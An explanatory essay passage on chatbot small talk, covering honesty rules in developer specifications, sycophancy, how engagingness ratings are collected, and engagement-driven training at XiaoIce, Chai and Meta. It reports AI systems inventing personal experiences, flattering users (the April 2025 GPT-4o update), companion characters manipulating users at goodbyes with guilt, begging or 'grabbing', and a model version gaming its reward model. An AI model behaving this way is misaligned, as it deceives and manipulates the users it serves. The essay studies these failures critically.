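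Stone and Stojnić leave open whether the chatbot itself means or asserts anything, so its story about a holiday it never took may be false without being a lie in the full sense. That distinction hardly matters to a user who believes the story. But Stone and Stojnić's argument also means that nobody can excuse "I'm doing well" as meaningless. If that answer is acceptable, it's because it leaves nobody with a false belief.

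### What the companies allow

OpenAI allows a model to exchange pleasantries, such as a natural answer to "how are you?", but not to tell white lies. In the company's example, a user who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him. "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" breaks the rule, because the model can't know that. In the approved reply, the model says that nobody can predict her answer and offers to talk about rebuilding trust.

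By the same reasoning, Jang wrote that giving a chatbot a fictional backstory, romantic interests or a "fear" of death would invite confusion and unhealthy dependence. But OpenAI's rule against lying is a default, which a developer or user can override with explicit instructions. A company that builds a companion chatbot on an OpenAI model could tell it to say it had been to the mountains, provided this didn't break other rules.

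OpenAI has revised the Model Spec twice since October 2025. Its summaries of the changes mention neither pleasantries nor white lies, but the August 2026 revision added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which covers the kind of failure Guinzburg encountered with ChatGPT. The company describes the document as partly a target, not a claim that its models already behave this way.

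*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic wrote for its chatbot Claude, applies honesty rules to "sincere" assertions, which Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. The rules don't apply to "performative" assertions, which both parties know are not a direct expression of Claude's views. Claude can describe the summit if a user asks it to play a mountaineer, but giving the same description when the user has only asked about its weekend would break the rule against creating false impressions of itself. "I'm doing well, thanks" could count as performative when both parties take it as a courtesy, though this extends the rule beyond Anthropic's examples, which are things like persuasive essays and role play.

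Anthropic makes honesty almost an absolute rule for Claude. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes Anthropic as wanting Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive" anyone, which leaves hardly any room for white lies. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of strict codes like this but accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely. In another post, he discusses a draft rule against lying that would exempt "statements generally understood to be pleasantries". He objects that the rule would get in the way of fiction, but in that passage he doesn't object to the exemption for pleasantries.

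A chatbot can be kind without white lies, though it takes more care. Anthropic gives the example of someone whose pet died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude can point out that hindsight makes things clearer than they were at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared, but it shouldn't necessarily say that nothing could have been done. Many people would say that to comfort a friend and think no worse of themselves, but Anthropic notes that Claude talks to so many people that a lie which seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

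Some users think such rules are patronising. The reader who objected to Jang's essay wrote that users like her "aren't confused" and that adults can decide for themselves what to make of a chatbot. That is a fair answer to the worry about confusion, and it fits Anthropic's distinction, because a user who wants a character with a past can ask for one. It doesn't answer the worry about dependence, since people can become attached to characters they know are fictional. TechRadar's *OpenAI's high-minded approach to AI-human relationships ignores reality* makes the opposite complaint, that people already feel intimate with chatbots however carefully companies design them. If so, honest pleasantries won't prevent attachment, but they will keep it from being based on experiences the chatbot made up.

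### Agreeing and flattering

Small talk is supposed to be agreeable. When Pam said it was a nice day, it would have been odd for Jock to disagree. In an OpenAI example, a user says that Massachusetts is their favourite state. The approved reply is that it's a wonderful state with charming towns. OpenAI considers it condescending to praise the state and then add the accurate but unnecessary correction that it is technically a commonwealth.

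Sycophancy is agreement or flattery at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Much of it concerns facts. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that many chatbots abandon correct answers when users challenge them and give more positive feedback on things users care about. Sycophancy can also be social, when the chatbot flatters the user or takes their side without getting any facts wrong. In Goffman's terms, the chatbot protects the user's face when the user would be better off without that protection.

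The same words can be good manners in one setting and sycophancy in another. Someone who says they love Massachusetts wants someone to share their enthusiasm and won't act any differently after hearing "wonderful". In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what the assistant thinks of a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. Praise alone counts as sycophantic here, because the user has asked for an opinion and the poem doesn't follow the usual 5-7-5 syllable pattern. The approved reply is still warm, and it mentions the syllable count while acknowledging that modern haiku often ignore the pattern.

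Complaints are harder, because people grumble in small talk and expect some sympathy. A chatbot can recognise that someone is annoyed without saying they are right. OpenAI gives the example of a teenager whose parents have grounded them for coming home 15 minutes late. The approved reply acknowledges that the punishment feels harsh and asks how they might make the time indoors more bearable. One rejected reply lectures them about responsibility, and another calls the parents' behaviour "pretty lame" and suggests sneaking out of the window next time.

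A chatbot should be more restrained with compliments than a friend should. Jess was kind to praise her friend's haircut. OpenAI doesn't want its models to make unsolicited personal remarks, such as adding to a weather forecast that the day is perfect for someone with the user's sense of style. Jess had seen the haircut she praised, but the chatbot in that example has not seen how the user dresses.

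Stone and Stojnić go further and argue that flattery can be wrong even when it's true. They imagine a future ChatGPT that could judge Guinzburg's essays and really found them stunning. In their view, lavish praise would still be manipulative, because it encourages people to overrate the system and use it compulsively. They infer this purpose largely from how one conversation went, which is weak evidence of what anyone designed. But accuracy shouldn't be the only test, because sincere praise can also be excessive.

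Written rules don't guarantee any of this. *SpecEval (2025)*, a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's Model Spec already forbade sycophancy.

A chatbot also has less to go on than a colleague when it decides whether to agree. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user says that their friends never understand them and that maybe they should stop talking to all of them. The user could be just grumbling or could mean to do it. A colleague might know the friends, remember the same complaint from last month and see the user having lunch with them on Thursday, so the colleague can say "oh, they're hopeless" and do no harm. The chatbot usually has only the user's side of the story. OpenAI rejects a reply that agrees people let you down and suggests relying on the chatbot instead. The approved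 reply says a short break might be fine and asks whether the user has told the friends how they feel.

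## What engagingness ratings measure

An engagingness rating is a person's judgment of how interesting a chatbot is or how much they would like to go on talking to it. Researchers can test a chatbot that reserves restaurant tables by checking whether it reserved the right one, but a chatbot that only chats has no task to check and no single right answer. Researchers therefore asked people what they thought of the chatbot and, in several well-known evaluations, whether it was engaging.

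### Stars for Alexa

In 2017 Amazon ran the Alexa Prize, a competition in which sixteen university teams built "socialbots" for its voice assistant. People who asked Alexa for a chat got one at random and didn't learn which. Afterwards they answered the question "how do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" with a rating from one to five stars. Users started more than a million conversations, which averaged 12 turns.

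Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) report in *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* that the ratings averaged about 3 stars with a standard deviation of 1.5. That is a very wide spread, since the standard deviation on a five-star scale can't be much more than 2. They also used the number of turns and conversation length as signs of engagement, which they defined as "a measure of interestingness". They recognised that repeated misunderstandings by the socialbot could also lengthen a conversation, but after looking at a random sample they thought the effect was negligible.

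Amazon also recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to rate conversations specifically for engagement, and their average rating was only 2.4. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that people give lower ratings when they judge how interesting a conversation is than when they judge the whole experience. The recruits may also have differed from ordinary users in other ways. But if Venkatesh and colleagues are right, people are sometimes willing to talk again to a chatbot that they don't find particularly interesting.

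### Enjoyment and its ingredients

*What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) measured enjoyment and several other qualities with separate questions. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, chatted for six turns with one of 28 versions of a chatbot or with another person. Both sides had a short invented character to play, such as someone left-handed who likes spring, and instructions to get to know each other.

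Crowdworkers rated engagingness by answering "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?", with four possible answers from "not at all" to "a lot". Other questions included "How interesting or boring did you find this conversation?" and "How much did the user seem to pay attention to what you said?" The crowdworkers also said how much the other party had tried to get to know them, and whether they thought it was a bot or a human.

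Stopping the chatbot from repeating itself improved the ratings more than anything else. The researchers also varied how often it asked questions:

| | Messages with a question | Enjoyment (1 to 4) | Listening (1 to 4) | Humanness (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 29% | 3.31 | 3.64 | 3.40 |
| Chatbot that rarely asked | 2% | 2.92 | 3.29 | 2.49 |
| Chatbot that asked half the time | 49% | 2.88 | 3.37 | 2.42 |
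| Chatbot that asked two thirds of the time | 66% | 3.07 | 3.23 | 2.42 |
| Chatbot that nearly always asked | almost 100% | 2.84 | 3.18 | 2.26 |

Of these four versions, crowdworkers most enjoyed the one that asked a question in two thirds of its messages, more than twice the human rate. The version that hardly asked anything came second. Crowdworkers thought the version that asked a question in half of its messages listened better than the one they enjoyed most. These differences are small, and each version had only about a hundred raters, so some of them may be due to chance.

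One chatbot nearly always asked a question, but only 12 per cent of crowdworkers said it asked too many. See and colleagues warn that people may be less tolerant in real life, because the instructions for this task were to get to know each other. The volunteers who made small talk with assistants in 2024 did complain when a single message contained several questions.

### Choosing between two transcripts

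One person's "somewhat" may be another person's "a lot", so researchers need many ratings to detect a difference between two chatbots. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) instead showed each rater two whole conversations side by side and asked them to choose between one speaker from each. For engagingness, the question was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?"

Li and colleagues chose this wording because raters agreed on the answer. They tried three versions of the question on a single pair of conversations, one with a person and one with a chatbot that kept repeating itself, and collected about 20 judgments for each version. With the wording they adopted, 87.5 per cent of raters gave the same answer, compared with 82.5 per cent for "Which speaker is more engaging to talk to?", a difference of about one rater. They acknowledged that agreement doesn't prove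 that people understand a question as the researcher intended. They also didn't test whether raters would have enjoyed a long conversation with the speaker they picked.

The raters read conversations that other people had with the chatbots. In a faster and cheaper version of the method, each chatbot talked to itself and the raters read those conversations instead. The rankings were almost the same, except for one chatbot whose conversations with itself quickly deteriorated. A chatbot can therefore get a good engagingness rating even if no person has talked to it.

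### Meena and BlenderBot

In 2020 Google introduced Meena, a chatbot trained on 40 billion words of social media conversation. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) wanted to measure how human-like Meena was rather than how engaging. Raters decided whether each reply made sense in context and, if it did, whether it was specific to that context. The final score, called the sensibleness and specificity average, was the average of the percentage of replies rated sensible and the percentage rated specific.

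The researchers showed why they needed the second question by building a program that replied "I don't know" to every question and "ok" to every statement. Raters thought 70 per cent of its replies made sense, compared with 62 per cent for DialoGPT, a serious chatbot of the time. None of its replies counted as specific, so its average across the two questions was 35 per cent, below DialoGPT's 51.

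In free conversation, 97 per cent of what people said made sense and 75 per cent was specific, for an average of 86 per cent. Meena averaged 79 per cent. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot built for long-term engagement, averaged only 31 per cent, although the volunteers who talked to it said it showed empathy and personality. The test put XiaoIce at a disadvantage, because most of the volunteers shared one account and the version they used was limited. Still, raters who judge only whether replies are sensible and specific give no credit for warmth.

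Facebook released BlenderBot a few months later. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020) compared it with Meena using the question about a long conversation, and raters preferred BlenderBot 75 per cent of the time. When raters compared BlenderBot with conversations between two people, they chose BlenderBot 49 per cent of the time, which is practically a tie.

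Roller and colleagues didn't believe that BlenderBot was nearly as good as this suggests. Raters saw short conversations one at a time, so they couldn't tell that it said much the same things to everyone. In 100 conversations it used the phrase "have any hobbies" 34 times, while people never used it in the same number of messages. It also tended to tell users who had a dog that it had one too and loved walking it. It couldn't remember earlier conversations, and the researchers expected it to become repetitive and dull over days or weeks.

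The tie also depended on who the people were. The human conversations were between Google employees, who may have known each other. When Roller and colleagues used conversations between crowdworkers instead, raters preferred BlenderBot by 56 to 44, though this could be chance. Raters also preferred the employees to the crowdworkers by 56 to 44. The researchers think the crowdworkers were less engaging because they had no social connection to start from. If so, the ratings slightly reflected relationships, but only between people who already had one.

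### After 2020

All of these chatbots are now obsolete, and their scores are not evidence about the far more capable models people use today. BlenderBot could take in only 128 tokens of the conversation, or roughly a hundred words. Researchers have also questioned the ratings themselves. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five ways of collecting such judgments from crowdworkers and found that the best method depended on the chatbots being compared.

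Other recent approaches include NC-Bench (2026), which tests particular conversational skills, and PersonaChatBench (2026), which has models reply to simulated users. Developers can also measure how long people stay or how often they return, and train chatbots to increase those figures.

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) uses ratings differently, to train a chatbot. The ratings come from 1,656 video conversations between people, who afterwards reported how positive or negative they had felt. A language model processes each transcript and divides the listener's single score among the other speaker's remarks, based on how much it estimates each one helped or hurt. In another version, the model also receives notes on the listener's smiles, gaze and tone of voice. The scores for individual remarks are used to train a reward model, which predicts a score for any reply, and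 the chatbot then learns to produce replies that score well. Evaluators judged the resulting conversations better than those produced using earlier ways of dividing the score.

This question about feelings is closer to what psychologists measure in experiments on small talk than the question about a long conversation is. But nobody asked the listeners which remarks had pleased them, so the division is the language model's guess.

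### What people were talking about

Developers described Meena and BlenderBot as "open-domain" chatbots, meaning they could talk about anything. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (Doğruöz and Skantze, 2022) examined what people had talked about. Two annotators sorted 50 of the published conversations with Meena and 50 of those between humans, using a list of 39 kinds of everyday conversation that earlier researchers had drawn from students' diaries. Both annotators classed 44 of the Meena conversations and 49 of the human ones as mainly small talk, defined in the list as talk to pass the time and avoid being rude.

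Doğruöz and Skantze blame the instructions, because people told only to "just chat" tend to make small talk. They conclude that the ratings are valid only for that kind of conversation. This limits what developers can claim for an "open-domain" chatbot, but it makes the ratings more relevant to small talk than their designers probably intended.

The small talk was odd, though. Doğruöz and Skantze point out that in a typical test the person and the chatbot have never met and will probably never talk again. They compare it to chatting at a bus stop or sitting next to a new acquaintance at a dinner party, except that people there share some surroundings, just as Jock and Pam could both see the weather. The test conversations with Meena also had to last at least 14 turns, so nobody could leave after a brief pleasantry.

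In a second study, one tester held 16 kinds of conversation, each once with BlenderBot and once with a person. Judges compared the two conversations of each kind, answering questions that included the one about a long conversation. They strongly preferred the person in nearly every kind, even small talk. The tester knew which partner was the chatbot, and there was only one pair of conversations for each kind, so the study doesn't overturn the earlier tie, but it does show how much the result can change when someone else talks with the chatbot.

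### Do the ratings measure one thing?

Researchers have not agreed on what "engaging" means. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 recent papers and found 21 differently named qualities that people had rated, 11 of which appeared in only one paper. *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (Liang and Li, 2021) found more than 27 such qualities in 105 papers and put engagingness and interestingness in the same group.

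The one paper in Finch and Choi's survey that rated engagingness defined it as including interesting content. Finch and Choi proposed a broader definition, under which an engaging reply must also "fulfill the particular conversational goals implied by the user". If someone says "nice day" to a chatbot while waiting for a file to load, "It is, isn't it?" may be all the person wants, even though it has no interesting content. Raters would score that reply low for interest but much higher for meeting the person's goals.

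Raters often disagree even when the question is fairly concrete. In the Meena evaluations, they agreed 76 per cent of the time on whether a reply made sense and 66 per cent of the time on whether it was specific. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.42 for sense and 0.30 for specificity.

Average ratings can be much more dependable than individual ones. In *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems* (2022), Ji, Graham and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with several chatbots and rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with statements such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting." The researchers adjusted the scores for harsh and lenient raters. They also included a chatbot that gave garbled, random replies, and excluded anyone who didn't rate it clearly below the rest. When they repeated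 the experiment, the chatbots' average scores correlated at 0.969 with those from the first run.

With enough raters, the disagreement between them is therefore not a serious problem. But repeating an experiment can't show whether it measured the right thing. Even if people reliably find one chatbot more interesting than another, we still don't know which is better at small talk.

The results for humanness raise a similar doubt. The most enjoyable chatbot in See and colleagues' study scored 3.07 for enjoyment, close to the human score of 3.31, but only 2.42 for humanness, compared with 3.40 for humans. See and colleagues concluded that a chatbot doesn't have to be human-like to be enjoyable. Developers may therefore not need their chatbots to invent personal experiences. But the finding also means that a near-human enjoyment score isn't evidence that a chatbot does for people what a human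 acquaintance does.

### Where ratings fit small talk

Some of the things that make small talk good also make people rate it highly. People want to feel that the other party is friendly and has heard what they said, and rating questions about enjoyment and listening measure this fairly directly. Many of the experiments on small talk also measured enjoyment.

Follow-up questions are good for both too, but researchers have to distinguish them from other questions. See and colleagues counted any message with a question mark, so relevant and irrelevant questions counted the same. In their example, someone says that their grandfather died last month. "Were you close to your grandfather?" follows from that, while "Do you have any pets?", the sort of reply their basic chatbot often gave, would be dreadful.

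Raters may not be good judges of attention either. See and colleagues tried to make the chatbot's replies relate more closely to what the person had just said. By their own reading, it ignored people less often, but the crowdworkers rated it a slightly worse listener. They suspect that the chatbot used rarer words and made less sense, and that the crowdworkers minded this more than bland, unrelated replies.

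### Where they part

Small talk is often deliberately obvious, like remarks about the weather. See and colleagues found that raters who compared two transcripts usually preferred a chatbot that used rarer words, and chose it as more interesting up to 84 per cent of the time. A developer who relied on this result would steer the chatbot away from remarks like "nice day".

Reading a transcript probably makes the problem worse. In Trinh's experiments on boring topics, having to listen and reply held people's attention, and a rater who only reads doesn't have to do either. Yet raters judged written excerpts in 16 of the 20 papers in Finch and Choi's survey, and talked to the chatbot first in only two.

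Reply length has a large effect on ratings. Roller and colleagues tested the same BlenderBot model with and without a minimum reply length. Without the minimum, its replies averaged 9.5 tokens and raters preferred it to people 21 per cent of the time. With the minimum, its replies averaged 21.3 tokens and the figure was 49 per cent. This doesn't directly conflict with the small-talk criteria, which favour brief replies, because the people in the human conversations averaged 18 tokens. Raters were rejecting unusually curt replies and choosing ones of about human length, so the result doesn't show that 100 tokens would be better still. Raters who choose a partner for "a long conversation" also have no reason to value one who can tell when to stop.

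People can't judge from a single conversation how well a chatbot keeps up an acquaintance, such as whether it will ask next week if Diana's children are better or ask for the third time if she has any hobbies. Alexa's question mentioned speaking again, but most people were only predicting how they would feel. Users who had talked to the same socialbot at least twice gave it 2.8 stars on average, compared with about 3 from users overall. The difference is slight, and they may not have known it was the same socialbot. This is still one of the few hints in this research about second meetings, and it doesn't suggest that users liked the socialbots more after talking to them again.

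### "I love tennis"

Adiwardana and colleagues illustrate specificity with a person who says "I love tennis." If the chatbot replies "That's nice," raters should mark the reply as not specific, because it would fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" counts as specific. But the small-talk criteria that Ramnauth and colleagues used in 2024 favour replies that are not specific, and their volunteers were far less specific than the chatbots. A developer who read both papers might not know which kind of reply to aim for.

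Much of the conflict disappears because the two groups use "specific" differently. Adiwardana and colleagues call a reply specific if it fits the remark it answers and wouldn't fit most others, while Ramnauth and colleagues mean that it has a lot of detail. "Do you play, or mostly watch?" is specific only in the first sense, because it fits a conversation about sport but contains hardly any detail. A paragraph on the history of the tennis racket would be specific in both senses, but the volunteers found that kind of reply tiresome.

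The question about playing is also better than the reply about Federer because it lets the chatbot respond to the mention of tennis without pretending to follow the sport. A chatbot that says it can't get enough of a tennis player is claiming to be a fan, much as BlenderBot claimed to have a dog.

Some conflict remains, because a reply that would fit anywhere is sometimes the right one. By Adiwardana and colleagues' figures, about 22 per cent of what people said made sense but wasn't specific. Some of those remarks were probably lazy, and the program that always said "ok" shows how bad a conversation can get if every reply is like that. But an "okay" in reply to "well, anyway" works because it adds nothing, and Jock's "yeah great" would fail the specificity test too. A chatbot trained to make every reply specific would exceed the human figure of 75 per cent, but it would keep making specific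 remarks about tennis when the other person was trying to leave.

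## What happens when a chatbot is trained to keep people talking

A company can measure how long people talk to its chatbot without surveying them. Engagement metrics, which count what users do, are easy to collect and cover every user.

Microsoft used the average number of turns in a session as a metric for XiaoIce, the companion chatbot it launched in China in 2014. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) call this metric conversation-turns per session and take a larger number to mean a more engaging chatbot. The first version of XiaoIce averaged 5 turns, and by 2016 the average had reached 23. In the company's own user study, conversations between people averaged 9.

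Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot could raise this number by repeatedly replying "I don't understand, what do you mean?", because people would need more turns to explain themselves. They therefore averaged it over millions of users and typically one to six months, expecting that people would give up on such a chatbot and the average would fall. This works well against bland replies, because they annoy people. But a chatbot that people find hard to leave could still have a high average over six months.

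*From Eliza to XiaoIce* (2018) presents long sessions as proof of XiaoIce's value to users in their daily lives. The longest ran to 7,151 turns over more than 29 hours. But Zhou and colleagues worried that users might become addicted, and set a 30-minute timeout on sessions to protect users' health. XiaoIce could also suggest going to bed if someone tried to start a long conversation at two in the morning. The developers evidently thought conversations could go on too long, but counting turns couldn't show when, so they had to set the limits themselves.

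In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues printed, a woman who has been waiting for a late train says she is exhausted and wishes XiaoIce good night. It replies, "But I am not sleepy yet." A few turns later she says good night again, seriously this time, and it remarks that it's almost time to say good morning. The conversation lasts more than thirty turns, and she talks about love and loneliness. Zhou and colleagues believe that XiaoIce helped her recover from a break-up, and she did say she was glad it was there. But if XiaoIce had wished her good night and she had gone to sleep, the short session would have counted as a poor one.

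### Chai's method

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In 2023 it published a way to train for longer conversations automatically. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, measured mean conversation length:

MCL = (1/|D|) × Σ |C|

D is a set of sessions, |D| is the number of sessions, and |C| is the number of messages the user sent in session C. Three sessions with 4, 10 and 16 user messages have a mean conversation length of 10.

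Irvine and colleagues thought it slow and expensive to pay people to compare replies, so they took their labels from what users had already done:

1. The company starts with a language model called GPT-J, which it has trained further on novels and other literature. Ordinary conversational data had made the replies bland.
2. Software goes through the logs and labels every reply the chatbot has sent. The label y is 1 if the user sent at least K more messages, and 0 otherwise. When K is 1, a reply counts as engaging if the user answers it at all.
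3. A smaller model, the reward model, learns to predict that label from the reply and the conversation before it: R(r) = P(y = 1 | r, conversation so far).
4. When a user writes something, the language model drafts several candidate replies, usually four. The reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score.

The company tested this by randomly assigning users to a chatbot with or without the reward model. Conversations were up to 70 per cent longer with the reward model, and the share of new users still active on day 30 rose by more than 30 per cent. The second figure is relative, so if 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30 per cent rise makes it 13. For comparison, delaying each reply by an extra second shortened conversations by about 3 per cent. The paper reads like a draft in places, with an X where a result should be, but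 the experiments were large, and the main effect is far bigger than its margin of error.

Irvine and colleagues based their metrics on what they call a "simple assumption", that people who find a chatbot's replies captivating will probably talk to it for longer and be more likely to come back. This is plausible, but the training relies on the reverse, that people who keep talking do so because they are captivated. They might also keep talking because the chatbot has misunderstood them, or because they are trying to leave politely.

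The app also asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2 per cent, which could be chance. When the company trained reward models on 12 million examples of whether the user answered, conversations grew by about 51 per cent. The replies people liked best may not be the ones that kept them talking. But the ratings also gave the model little to learn from, because 84 per cent of them were four stars.

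### What the label does to a goodbye

When K is 1, only the chatbot's last reply in each conversation counts as a failure. In a conversation with ten replies, the first nine count as engaging and the tenth does not, however good it was, so the chatbot can't get credit for ending a conversation well.

Suppose a user writes "I should get to bed" and the language model drafts four replies. The probabilities here are invented.

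| Draft reply | Chance that the user answers |
|---|---|
| "Sleep well!" | 0.15 |
| "Sleep well. I hope the interview goes all right tomorrow." | 0.30 |
| "Already? It's only eleven." | 0.60 |
| "Bed? Or are you just scared I'll win the next round?" | 0.80 |

If 100 earlier users had received "Sleep well!", 85 would have put down their phones, so the logs would contain 85 failures and 15 successes. The teasing question would have 80 successes and 20 failures. The reward model learns this pattern, so the app sends the question. The second reply ranks third, although it is the best of the four by the standards of human small talk, since it accepts that the user is leaving and refers to something in their life.

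This can happen even if nobody at the company wants it or writes an instruction to keep people up. The reward model only has to predict accurately what users do next.

The question counts as a success even if the user only answers "Ha, no, good night." Irvine and colleagues also tried setting K to 2, so that a reply counts only if the user sends two more messages, and found that this lengthened conversations further. This setting would stop the quick refusal from counting, but "Sleep well!" would count as a success even less often, because hardly anyone sends two more messages after being wished good night.

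The paper doesn't report how the chatbot responded to goodbyes, so we don't know whether it learned to do this. Goodbyes are also a small part of conversation, and a reward model might learn more from everything else.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied goodbyes to chatbots in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent contained a farewell, and the share was over half among some of the longest conversations.

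They then tested six companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times on each app and judged whether each reply to the goodbye was emotionally manipulative. They counted 59 per cent of these replies as manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57 per cent on Talkie, 31 per cent on Replika, 26.5 per cent on Character.ai and 13.5 per cent on Chai. The average for these five was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none.

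About a third of the manipulative replies suggested the user was leaving too soon. Some of these may be fairly innocent, since hosts say "you're leaving already?" at the door to show they enjoyed the visit. Replies in which the character claimed to be hurt or described grabbing the user's arm are harder to defend.

Chai had published a method of rewarding replies that users answer, yet it had the lowest rate of manipulative replies of the five. That makes it harder to blame such training for the manipulation, though Chai's app may have changed since 2023. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the manipulative replies came from training for engagement, developers' instructions or something else. A model told to play a possessive lover might also produce clingy replies simply because possessive lovers are clingy in fiction.

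The researchers' experiments give better evidence of these replies' effect. In one, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then sent a farewell. Jessie answered with one of six replies, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a farewell and one of the replies, then rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

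| Jessie's reply | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Asks if the user is just going to leave without answering | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Begs the user to stay because it exists only for them | 0.93 | 70.0 |
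| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 73.8 |

The largest reported effect was up to 14 times more messages after the goodbye. The ratio is so large partly because almost nobody writes again after a neutral goodbye. The participants also said goodbye when they were told to, not when they had decided to leave. But the researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies must have caused the difference.

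People stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious or, in some cases, because the more forceful replies made them angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. Among 250 people who wrote again after a manipulative reply, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, and one person whom Jessie had just "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening. This courtesy helps people part on good terms in human conversation, but a company that counts messages would record it as engagement.

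The begging and the grabbing made people much more inclined to quit, so a company that cared about its reputation would have some reason to remove them. The promise of one more thing was the most effective way to keep people talking. They recognised it as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, but it didn't make them much more inclined to quit, so companies can't rely on complaints to warn them about it. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, the promise worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. Those who received it were more curious than those who received a neutral goodbye, but no keener on continuing.

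### Training on approval

Developers could avoid the problem with goodbyes by asking users whether they liked a reply. Someone on their way to bed can give "Sleep well!" a thumbs-up and then leave. But training on approval can make a chatbot sycophantic, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million at the time.

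On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they probably made the problem worse.

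Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company trusted the users' response and later called this "the wrong call". It had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage. Asking users whether they liked the model was unlikely to reveal its sycophancy, because the model had become too good at pleasing them.

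The company described this as an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the thumbs ratings may have done harm only in combination with the others. Still, the explanation fits the way people grumble in small talk and hope for sympathy. If they give a thumbs-up to replies that take their side, the model learns to do so. That may be harmless when a user is complaining about a delayed train, but it could do harm when the user is deciding whether to resign over a quarrel with a colleague.

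### What companies optimise now

Meta has published the most detailed recent account of how a large company trains chatbots for social conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The paper describes these models as "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Most of the work dates from 2024 and early 2025, so Meta may have changed its approach since.

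The main reward comes from trained annotators, who compare replies and choose the more engaging one. Meta also tried predicting five user actions, such as reacting with a heart, and kept two of the predictions for choosing training examples: whether the user gives a thumbs-up, and whether they continue the conversation within ten minutes. The second closely resembles Chai's label and has the same problem with goodbyes, but it has less influence here because the annotators' choices provide the main reward.

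The company tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week. Seven of the eight versions it tested after the public launch increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how often people used the characters at all, and 19.4 per cent in usage among those who did.

The exception was version 12. On users' conversations, the reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, well above the usual range, but use fell by 2.9 per cent. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well without pleasing users. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65 per cent as a warning. This guards against a reward model that predicts engagement badly, but wouldn't help if it predicted engagement well and people were staying for bad reasons. The main qualities they monitor in replies include length, emojis, preachiness and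 needless refusals, none of which concerns how the chatbot responds when someone wants to go.

People can keep talking to a chatbot for bad reasons. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had been drawn into delusions. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, the rest was more than 50 per cent longer. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to flirt and to stay. But a label that records only whether the user continued doesn't separate cause from correlation either, so training on it would reward the chatbot for those messages.

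For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. After talking about feeling low, one man told his companion that he felt better. It asked him to say more about how he was feeling now, and whether it was "a soft warmth, or just relief". A human friend would probably have been pleased and not asked for more. Another man's companion wished him a good day at school and said it wanted to hear that evening how his day had gone. This message also encouraged him to return, but it let him leave first, and people who like each other say much the same thing.

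### Messages nobody asked for

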